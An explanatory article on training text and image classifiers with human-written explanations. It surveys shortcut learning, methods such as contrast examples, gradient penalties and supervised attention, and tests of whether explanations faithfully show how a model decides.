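# Training AI models on human-written explanations: human-like reasoning, faithfulness and trust

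## What are human-written explanations, and why train models on them?

A human-written explanation is a person's stated reason for an answer. In machine learning, it accompanies a training example. For a film review labelled "negative", for instance, someone might mark the phrases that make it negative or write a sentence saying why it is. Researchers have trained models on such explanations since the early 2000s, mostly in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. At first they wanted to train good models from fewer examples, according to *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022). Later they also wanted models that avoid relying on accidental patterns and explain their answers well.

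Most training uses only labels, which are the correct answers for a large number of inputs. The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels. Labels don't include the reasons for the answers, so the model can learn to rely on any pattern that accompanies the right answers in the training data, including an accidental one.

### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a mid-1990s research project that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one system, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors believe that asthma raises the risk, but the rule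 fitted the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the project's doctors also suspected that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

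The rule would be dangerous even if every label in those records were correct, because the records didn't show why the asthmatic patients survived. Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each fact about a patient one weight, learned the same pattern, but the researchers could fix it by changing the weight. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project (on one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they had surely learned the asthma rule too. The researchers knew several ways to repair that fault, but they kept the networks out of the clinical trial because nobody could tell what else in them needed repair. For example, perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy is safe. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable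 model on similar records, it learned the asthma rule too. It also assigned lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

Models trained on text can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. In natural language inference, a common task for language models, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, holds about 570,000 such pairs. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to determine the label. But *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier team trained a network that saw only the hypotheses, and it got 67% of the labels right, where guessing would get about a third. It could do this because some words appear mostly with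 one label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments.

Camburu and colleagues tested whether a network could also use the same giveaways to write correct explanations. They collected explanations for the whole of SNLI and trained a network to write one from the hypothesis alone. About 7 of the first 100 explanations it wrote for the test set were correct, while a network of the same kind predicted 66 of the 100 labels correctly. Part of that gap arose because networks in 2018 struggled to write correct explanations at all. Even a similar network that saw both premise and hypothesis got only about half of its explanations right, though that is still far more than 7%. Accidental patterns that are enough to predict a label are seldom enough to explain it, which is a large part of the case for collecting explanations.

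### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

In one pair from the e-SNLI dataset, the premise has a racing dog running on a track, the hypothesis has it running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". A highlight explains the label by marking parts of the input, here the words that clash, such as "track" and "yard". A free-text explanation does it in a sentence, by saying that people do not usually have a race track in their yard. Unlike the highlight, the sentence can add a fact about the world that appears in neither the premise nor the hypothesis, and this fact explains why the two words clash. Some datasets instead use structured explanations, which people write within a fixed format, for example by choosing the sentence that holds the answer, matching the phrases that refer to the same thing and then drawing the inference.

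Much of the literature, including many paper titles, calls highlights "rationales". Highlights work badly for some labels because the reason for the label is something missing from the text. Suppose the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis says a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The right label is "neutral" because the premise doesn't say whether he is running, and an annotator can't highlight a missing fact. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, describes the same problem in a dataset of personal attacks, where harmless comments have nothing to highlight because they contain no attack. Designers of training methods have had to work around this. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) presents a method that uses highlights only for posts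 labeled "offensive" or "hate speech" and trains on the label alone for normal posts.

### Who writes them

People produced the explanations in at least nine out of ten of the datasets that Wiegreffe and Marasović list. Most were crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks; students, domain experts and the researchers themselves wrote others. The remaining datasets drew at least partly on automatic collection, for instance from web pages. As far as the two reviewers knew, all of the datasets were in English. Sizes vary enormously:

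| Dataset | Task | Form of explanation | Who explained | Examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Highlights and free text | Crowd workers | about 569,000 |
| FEVER | Does a text support a claim? | Highlights (whole sentences) | Crowd workers | about 136,000 |
| HotpotQA | Questions about a text | Highlights (whole sentences) | Crowd workers | 112,779 |
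| CoS-E (version 1.11) | Commonsense questions with answer options | Highlights and free text | Crowd workers | 10,962 |
| Evidence Inference (version 1.0) | Did a treatment change an outcome in a trial? | Highlights | Doctors | 10,137 |
| MovieReviews | Is a review positive or negative? | Highlights | The researchers | 1,800 |

Building e-SNLI required detailed instructions and several rounds of checks. Each worker saw a premise and hypothesis with their label and first marked the words that seemed essential to the label. For a contradiction, the worker had to mark at least one word in each sentence. The worker then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of the marked words and add others, so that it would state a link between them. Software in the browser rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or that simply copied the premise or hypothesis. The 6,325 workers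 wrote about 860 explanations each. Camburu and colleagues then searched for uninformative templates such as "just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched one. After grading a sample of 1,000 by hand, they estimated the remaining error rate at 9.6% overall and nearly 20% for entailments, where workers often gave only one of several necessary reasons.

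CoS-E had looser rules. In one version, the explanation for 529 different questions is "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys". A single worker probably wrote all of them.

Even carefully collected explanations have problems. People explain the same answer differently. On BLEU, which measures shared wording on a scale from 0 to 100, a third worker's explanation of an e-SNLI pair scored only 22.5 against the first two. The workers were also explaining a label that somebody else had chosen, so it is unclear how far their explanations record their own reasoning. Collecting explanations also takes time. Hartmann and Sonntag cite an early study in which marking the relevant passages took annotators twice as long as labelling documents alone.

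### What people use them for

Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish three uses for human explanations. An explanation can be an extra training signal for the task itself, so that the model learns from both the label and the reason. It can be an example of the explanations the model should produce, as a translator's work is for machine translation. Or it can be a standard for judging the model's explanations, usually by how closely they agree with it.

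Hartmann and Sonntag list the expected benefits of the first use. A model that also receives reasons may need fewer labelled examples, perform better out-of-domain (on data from a different source than its training data), and pick up fewer accidental patterns. They add that users who give a model feedback want to offer more than a correct label. Researchers are still studying the approach. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), for example, re-implements two methods for training hate-speech detectors on highlights and compares all-or-nothing labels and highlights with graded ones.

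The third use can mislead researchers. An attribution scores each part of the input by its estimated contribution to the model's output. A highlight can be treated as a score of one for each marked word and zero for the rest, so a researcher can measure the distance between the two. A close match makes the attribution plausible, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as convincing to people, but not necessarily faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People cannot judge that by looking, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness intervene on the model or its input instead. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation.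 If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that never took place, and they think this may be the worst case.

An internal representation is the pattern of numbers inside a model that encodes an input while the model processes it. The network in e-SNLI represented each sentence as 4,096 numbers. Warranted trust is trust that matches a system's actual reliability, so that people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. If somebody made the model worse and its users trusted it as much as before, their trust came from something else, perhaps a polished interface.

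### Five claims in a chain

The hope behind training on explanations joins several claims that people often make in one breath:

1. The model comes to rely on what people rely on.
2. Its internal representations become more human-like.
3. Its decisions improve.
4. Its explanations become truthful.
5. People's trust in it becomes warranted.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, for instance, goes directly from the first claim to the fourth. It states that matching a model's attention (the weights that set how much it draws on each word) to human highlights leads to explanations that are both plausible and faithful. That may be true of a given model, but it needs its own evidence, because each claim can hold without the next.

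In the racing dog example, a model might rely on the right words, "track" and "yard", only because it has learned that the two together usually go with "contradiction". It would have nothing like a person's idea of two separate places, and it would also answer "contradiction" for a dog that runs from the track to the yard.

Human-like representations may not improve decisions either. Whether they do depends largely on how good people are at the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention detecting lies and predicting reoffending as tasks that people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. It also depends on what counts as an improvement. A pneumonia model that treated asthma as a danger, as doctors do, would fit the old hospital records less well, because asthmatic patients in those records survived more often. But it would be a safer guide to which patients a hospital should admit.

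A model's decisions can improve without its explanations becoming more truthful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on human-written explanations, produces a text about it. This training rewards the second component for sounding like a person, but it doesn't guarantee that the text reflects what the first component did.

Even a truthful explanation may fail to produce warranted trust. According to Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, trust based on a model's reasoning requires that the user understand how the model actually reasons and that this reasoning match the user's idea of good reasoning. A small decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to follow. But a layperson who follows one through a specialist medical question still doesn't know whether its questions are the right ones.

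Explanations can also help users rely on a system usefully without being truthful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they would believe the answers with sensible-looking marks, even though the marks have nothing to do with how the system decides.

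## How does a model learn from highlighted words?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a penalty called the loss. The loss ordinarily depends only on the labels, so highlights have no effect until researchers convert them into something the training procedure can use. Since 2007, they have done this by building extra training examples, adding a term to the loss, giving the model a second task, or restricting what the model sees.

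### Deleting the highlight

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) introduced the idea with film reviews. A model can learn which of a review's hundreds of words matter from a large number of labelled reviews, but highlights can reduce the number it needs. One of the three researchers highlighted 1,800 reviews, marking an average of eight or nine passages in each. The guidelines for annotators gave "the romance was enchanting" as an example.

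Their model was a linear support vector machine, a standard method for classifying texts at the time. It gives a weight to each of the 17,744 words and punctuation marks in its vocabulary and scores a review by adding up the weights of those that occur in it. A high score means "positive" and a low one "negative".

To use a highlight, Zaidan and colleagues copied the review and deleted the highlight from the copy, which they called a contrast example. A positive review that has lost "the romance was enchanting" may still be positive, but it contains less evidence for that label, so the model should be less sure of it. They therefore added a requirement to the training. If *x* is the original review, *v* the copy and *w* the list of weights, then for a positive review

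$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \geq \mu$$

The original must score higher than the copy by at least a margin µ if the review is positive, and lower by at least µ if it is negative. The training procedure can break this requirement for some highlights but incurs a penalty for doing so, which allows for highlights that are wrong.

The original and the copy differ only in the deleted words, so their scores differ only because of those words' weights. The requirement makes these weights have a substantial total but doesn't fix how much each word contributes, so the model can still learn from other reviews that "enchanting" matters more than "romance".

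With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlights on only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. An ordinary model trained only on the highlighted text did worse than one trained only on the rest of the text. So the unmarked text held a good deal of useful evidence, which is not surprising, since the guidelines told annotators that they need not mark everything. This causes problems for some later methods, because unmarked words are not necessarily irrelevant.

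Contrast examples also depend on being able to delete the highlight cleanly. Zaidan and colleagues give the example of a picture of an "8" with the crossing in the middle highlighted, because it distinguishes the figure from a "0". Painting those pixels black or white would create a new shape rather than remove the evidence. In text, deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence, which matters little to a model that only adds up word weights but may cause errors in a more complex one. Despite these problems, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reused contrast examples to test a model's explanations after training.

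### Penalising the wrong reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained models on such marks without deleting anything. Their method uses the input gradient, which has one number for each input feature, such as a pixel in an image. The number is the rate at which the model's output changes when that feature changes very slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the probability of "7" by 0.002, the gradient at that pixel is 0.2. A large gradient, positive or negative, means the output is sensitive to that feature.

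Input gradients are also quick to compute, which matters because training recomputes them at every step. On images of digits, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds per explanation with input gradients and 1.54 seconds with LIME, a popular method that makes many altered copies of the input and measures how the output changes.

In this method a person marks the features that should *not* matter. The loss has three terms:

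$$L = \sum_{n}\Big(-\log p_n + \lambda_1 \sum_{d \in M_n} g_{nd}^2\Big) + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label of training example *n*, *M* is the set of features a person has marked as irrelevant in that example, *g* is the input gradient at a marked feature *d*, and the θs are the model's parameters. Ross and colleagues compute *g* as the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of all the labels. They call the three terms, in order, "right answers", "right reasons" and "regular".

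The "right answers" term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training on labels. For one example, the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 when that probability is 10%.

The "right reasons" term squares the input gradient at each marked feature and adds up the results, so it is zero only if slight changes to the marked features don't affect the output. Examples without marks add nothing to the term, so people don't have to mark the whole dataset.

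The "regular" term adds up the squares of all the parameters. This is a common way to keep the parameters small and does not involve explanations.

The weight λ₁ sets how much the reasons count relative to the answers. Researchers usually choose such a weight by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data from the same source. That can fail here because the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, so a model that uses the pattern will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. If λ₁ is far too high, the labels hardly count and the model does no better than guessing.

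Training penalises large gradients on irrelevant features rather than small gradients on relevant ones, because a relevant feature can have a small gradient. When a network gives a 99.9% probability that an image shows a 7, slightly changing one pixel in the stroke of the 7 barely moves that probability. The gradient there is close to zero even though the network should be using the stroke. Requiring large gradients on relevant features would therefore penalise confident predictions. Nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas zero is an obvious target for a feature that shouldn't matter.

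### Two experiments with misleading images

Ross and colleagues first tried the method on images of five by five coloured pixels, designed so that either of two rules would identify the class. In every image of class 1, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In class 2, neither was true. When trained on the labels alone, the network learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule.

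This switch took about 1,000 marked images (5% of the dataset). But the network was trained on batches of 256 images, so if only a few images were marked, most batches would contain none. When the researchers put marked images in every batch, 50 (0.2% of the dataset) were enough. With intermediate numbers of marked images or weaker penalties, the network often learned a mixture of the two rules.

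The better-known experiment, Decoy MNIST, used a standard collection of handwritten digits called MNIST. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images the square's shade depended on the digit, so the network could use the shade to identify the digit, but in the test images the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same kind of network reached on ordinary MNIST.

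Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the experiment and saw the same recovery, from 78.9% without the penalty to 98.8% with it. A method that rewards attributions for falling on the right area worked nearly as well on the digits, at 96.6%. On a version with pictures of clothing, it reached 58.2%, no better than an untreated network (58.3%), while the penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 89.4%. Rewarding a network for using the right area doesn't stop it from also using the wrong one. Friedrich and colleagues add that people usually find it easier to say what is irrelevant than exactly what is relevant.

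In these experiments the researchers had planted the misleading feature themselves, so they knew exactly where to put the marks. The feature also occupied its own part of the input. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) describes a version of MNIST in which the misleading feature is colour, which occupies the same pixels as the digit. The gradient penalty did not raise test accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing. A penalty on a different kind of attribution raised it to 31%, which is still poor.

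Ross and colleagues also have a procedure for when nobody knows which features to mark as irrelevant. They train a network, mark the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, train another network, and repeat. This produces a set of networks that use different features, and an expert can choose among them. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already avoided the squares.

### Training the attention weights

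Marking individual input features works better for images than for text. A neural network receives each word as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and an annotator cannot tell which of those numbers should matter. Researchers can combine the gradients for a word into one score, but much of the work on text uses attention instead, which already assigns one weight to each word.

In the simplest form of attention, the network computes a list of numbers for each word and gives the word a score. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Then it multiplies each list by its word's weight, adds the lists together, and predicts the label from the total. Ordinary training sets these weights using only the labels. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a network to tell who feels positively or negatively about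 whom in a sentence, and its attention often missed the words that expressed the feeling.

Supervised attention corrects this with an explanation loss, an extra penalty for the distance between the attention weights and the highlight:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{distance}(\text{attribution}, \text{highlight})$$

*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses this form with attention, with gradients and with attributions from a separately trained model. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, it is the dominant way to train language models on highlights.

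Suppose a text has three words with attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and a person has marked only the second, so the highlight is 0, 1, 0. The weights differ from the highlight by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the mean absolute error is one third. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, its task loss is 0.22, and with λ = 1 the total loss is about 0.56. Training can lower this total by making the model surer of the label or by moving attention to the marked word. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, the mean absolute error falls to 0.13.

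If the person had marked two of the three words, the highlight values would add up to 2, while the attention weights would still add up to 1. The mean absolute error could then never fall below one third, and it would be the same whether the attention was shared between the two marked words or all on one of them. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by giving each of two marked words a target of 0.5. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. For pairs of people or things with no feeling between them, the target is equal attention on every word.

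Most distances also push the attention on unmarked words towards zero, although some of those words may be relevant. Joshi and colleagues describe a less strict alternative, the order loss, which requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. This loss is already zero in the three-word example, because 0.5 is more than 0.3. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) distinguishes highlights from useful attention. It trains a separate model to convert highlights into attention weights, then applies that model to new tasks with little training data.

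Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have many sets of attention weights, called "heads". BERT, a 2018 model that much of this research uses, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so researchers have to decide which of the 144 heads should match the highlighted words. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, average the heads of the last layer. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a single head and reports that using any other head in the upper half of the network hardly changes the results.

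The right λ depends on the scale of the two terms, so researchers have to search for it. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), which uses the same general form, tries nine values between 0.001 and 10.

### Predicting the highlight as a second task

Researchers can also train the model to predict the highlight as an additional output, without training its attributions directly. One part of the model predicts the label and another predicts whether a person would mark each word. Both sit on top of a shared body, and the loss adds up their errors. Researchers hope that learning to find the marked words will change the shared parameters in ways that also help predict the label. Zaidan and colleagues sketched a version of this method in 2007.

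But nothing in this loss connects the two outputs. A model could learn to mark "track" and "yard" in the racing dog example and still base its label on some other word. When Pruthi and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews, the second task helped less than supervised attention. With 1,200 training reviews, accuracy was 81.1% without highlights, 82.5% with the second task and 84.0% with supervised attention. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, suggest that either the marking part learns too little from the highlights or the label part doesn't fully use what the shared parameters have learned.

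A related method does connect them. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, work with whole sentences and train in two steps:

1. The network learns to sort sentences into three groups: evidence for a positive label, evidence for a negative label, and neutral. A sentence counts as evidence if it contains a highlight.
2. The network computes a list of numbers for each sentence and multiplies it by the probability that the sentence is evidence (for whichever label is more likely). It adds up the results for the whole document and learns to predict the label from the total.

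The predicted highlights work as attention weights over sentences. On film reviews, the network reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for a similar network that learned its sentence weights from the labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the sentences with the highest probabilities are, by construction, the ones the network relied on most. Every sentence keeps some weight, and the medical articles in their other experiments had about 300 sentences each, usually with one or none marked. The small contributions of hundreds of neutral sentences could add up to more than that of the top sentence.

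### Selecting words, then classifying from those alone

A stricter design removes the other words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) splits the model into a generator, which selects a few words from the text, and an encoder, which predicts the answer from those words alone. The original version needed no human highlights, because the generator was trained to make short selections that were still sufficient for the right prediction.

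The original design was hard to train because the generator either keeps a word or drops it, with nothing in between, so the usual method of improving a network by small adjustments doesn't apply directly. It learned from randomly sampled selections instead, and the results varied a lot from run to run. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) simplified the process by training the parts separately. An ordinary model scores the words, a selector keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a new classifier trains only on what the selector kept.

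Human highlights are easy to add as examples of which words to select. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) describes a version in which the loss adds a penalty for each highlighted word that the selector gives a low probability.

With this design, the classifier can use only the selected words. Jain and colleagues call such explanations faithful by construction, which is true for the classifier. But the explanations don't show how the classifier got from the words to the label, or why the selector chose those words. The selector has read the whole text, so it may already have determined the label. Pruthi and colleagues mention an extreme case, an explanation that marks the first word for one label and the second word for the other. A selector and a classifier that train together could in principle develop such a code. Training the selector on human highlights makes that less likely, but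 it may reduce accuracy if the highlights leave out useful evidence, as they did in the film reviews.

### The assumption behind the explanation loss

The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues act directly on the model's behaviour, because they change how it scores a text with and without the marked words. An explanation loss acts only on an attribution. As Ross and colleagues state, this approach assumes that if explanations faithfully describe the model's behaviour, making them match human knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. If the explanations are not faithful, training may change them without changing the behaviour.

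Input gradients meet the condition in a narrow sense. They describe exactly how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but a network can be insensitive to a slight change in the shade of a grey square and still respond to a large one. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly different attribution methods highlighted the squares in Decoy MNIST. After training with the gradient penalty, the score for input gradients fell from 23% to zero, but the score for LIME fell only from 60% to 32%. We can't tell from the zero which method is right, because the training was designed to lower that score. The recovery in test accuracy is much better evidence that the network had stopped depending on the squares.

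The assumption is weaker still for attention. DeYoung and colleagues cite a series of studies that found attention weights are not, in general, faithful explanations, probably because networks mix information between words. Jain and colleagues explain that the numbers a transformer holds for one word may contain information from any other word in the text. In the racing dog example, training could move one head's attention onto "track" and "yard", but the numbers stored for those words would also carry information from the rest of both sentences, and the other 143 heads could still attend to any word. The explanation loss would fall, but the model might still make its decisions in the same way as before.

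## How can one test whether an explanation shows how a model decides?

A falling explanation loss doesn't show whether a model decides differently, so researchers need a separate test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither people's opinions of an explanation nor its agreement with human highlights can serve as that test, because both measure plausibility. Human highlights mark the words that *should* matter, but a faithful explanation has to give the model's actual reasons, even when the model is wrong or is right for bad reasons. Suppose a model answers "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "nobody". A faithful explanation would mark only that word, so it would score badly against the highlights in e-SNLI, which mark words in both sentences of a contradiction.

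An explanation's usefulness is also a poor test of whether it shows how a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers with random marks, which look sensible only when the answer is right. Its explanations would pass the test despite being random. The same problem arises to a lesser degree whenever explanations tend to look more convincing for right answers than for wrong ones.

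### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg sort the existing tests of faithfulness by what they assume about a model's reasoning:

1. **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method of explanation therefore fails if it explains two such models differently, or if following the explanation leads to a different decision from the model's.
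2. **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method fails if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs with the same output.
3. **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. An attribution can then be faithful, and researchers can check it by deleting the parts with the highest scores.

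Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse these assumptions, and exceptions are easy to find. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues with coloured squares, a network that used the corners and one that used the top row would give the same answer as each other for every image in the dataset, but for different reasons. In the racing dog example, "track" and "yard" clash only as a pair, so their contributions aren't independent. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), large language models cause further problems because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer.

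Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation simplifies the process it describes and so must go wrong somewhere. A researcher who wants to prove a method unfaithful will therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and they consider this unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. It might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

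### Deleting the marked words

DeYoung and colleagues included two graded measures in ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label when it sees the full text *x*. If *r* is the marked words and *x* \ *r* is the text without them, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

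Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence is 85% with only the marked words as input and 30% with only the rest of the review. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the marked words are almost enough. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so they mattered a great deal.

An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. If a review calls a film both "enchanting" and "superb", marking only "enchanting" may give a good sufficiency score but a poor comprehensiveness score, because "superb" remains after "enchanting" is removed. Marking the entire review scores well on both measures but explains nothing, so comparisons have to control how many words each explanation marks. For attributions, which score every word, ERASER either takes as many of the top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or averages the results for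 the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

ERASER measures plausibility separately, by overlap with human highlights. For example, a model might mark five words and a person six, with four in common. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked (4/5), and recall is the share of the person's words that the model also marked (4/6). Token F1 is a kind of average of the two, here 0.73. Intersection over union is the number of shared words divided by the number that either marked, here 4/7, or 0.57. ERASER counts a passage as a match if this figure is above 0.5.

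The method that gave more plausible explanations was often not the more faithful one. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, which works from altered copies of the input. Attention ranked the human-marked words higher than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, for example, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME, 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. LIME has some advantage on this test because both LIME and the test work by removing words.

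### Texts unlike the training data

The main flaw of deletion tests is that a text with most of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a special symbol for missing text. That symbol never appeared in the training data, so the model's response to it depends largely on the random numbers the model started with and on the training settings. The test score therefore depends largely on them too.

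Their remedy is to train on shortened texts as well. For each text in a batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, but it changed the test scores considerably. On SNLI, sufficiency for an explanation method called Anchors rose from 0.12 to 0.31 (lower is better). On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness of any method fell from 0.73 to 0.48 (higher is better). The explanations had looked better on the ordinary models because strange inputs easily push those models' confidence to one extreme or the other.

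The remedy requires the ability to train the model, and it tests the retrained model rather than the original. Later work still recommends similar training. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also masks words during training, and in a statistical check, masked texts consistently resembled the training data only for models trained this way. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a masking test is valid only if the model was trained on masked texts.

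Without such training, the choice of model can affect the score more than the quality of the explanation does. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) reports that models with the same design and similar accuracy can get very different scores. In one example, a classifier keeps calling a film review positive no matter how many words the researchers mask. A test that counts how many words must be masked before the label changes would give even a perfect explanation of that decision the worst possible score. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that large language models may also still predict a sentiment after every word that expresses one is removed, or refuse to answer because the text has become too odd.

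When a test removes text based on an attribution method's scores, the amount left varies by method. A method may therefore do worse just because the test removed a different amount of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this.

### How human highlights score

Researchers often treat human highlights as the ideal explanation. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran deletion tests on such highlights with six datasets and four kinds of model, and the results were mixed. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT and the most accurate of the four, removing the highlighted words lowered confidence by 0.3 to 0.5. Showing it only the highlighted words lowered confidence by 0.23 on e-SNLI. On five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than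 for simpler and less accurate models.

A poor score can have several causes. The annotator may have missed something. In one online comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, so the model was just as confident without the marked insult. The model can also be at fault. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. Those two words are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but when RoBERTa saw only the highlighted words, its confidence in its answer almost disappeared.

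The measure can also mislead. For a harmless comment with nothing highlighted, the "marked words" are an empty text. The model had learned to call an empty text harmless, so the empty highlight looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the fall in confidence when the model is given an empty text. In the example of the positive review, a sufficiency of 0.05 is impressive if the model's confidence in "positive" is only 20% for an empty text, but if that confidence is 85%, the marked words have added nothing.

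They also trained RoBERTa on the highlighted words alone. On e-SNLI, this model classified examples from their highlights much more accurately than a model trained on full texts. So part of the original drop came from the unfamiliar form of the input rather than from missing information. Kamp and colleagues (2025) studied the separate question of whether sufficient highlights help a model learn.

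### Predicting the model's other answers

Deletion tests need an explanation that consists of words from the input, which rules out most free-text explanations. These can take a test of simulatability instead: does the explanation help an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test on 18 language models. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, sees all this except the explanation and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient. Then it guesses again with the explanation. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the normalised gain is

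$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 30%.

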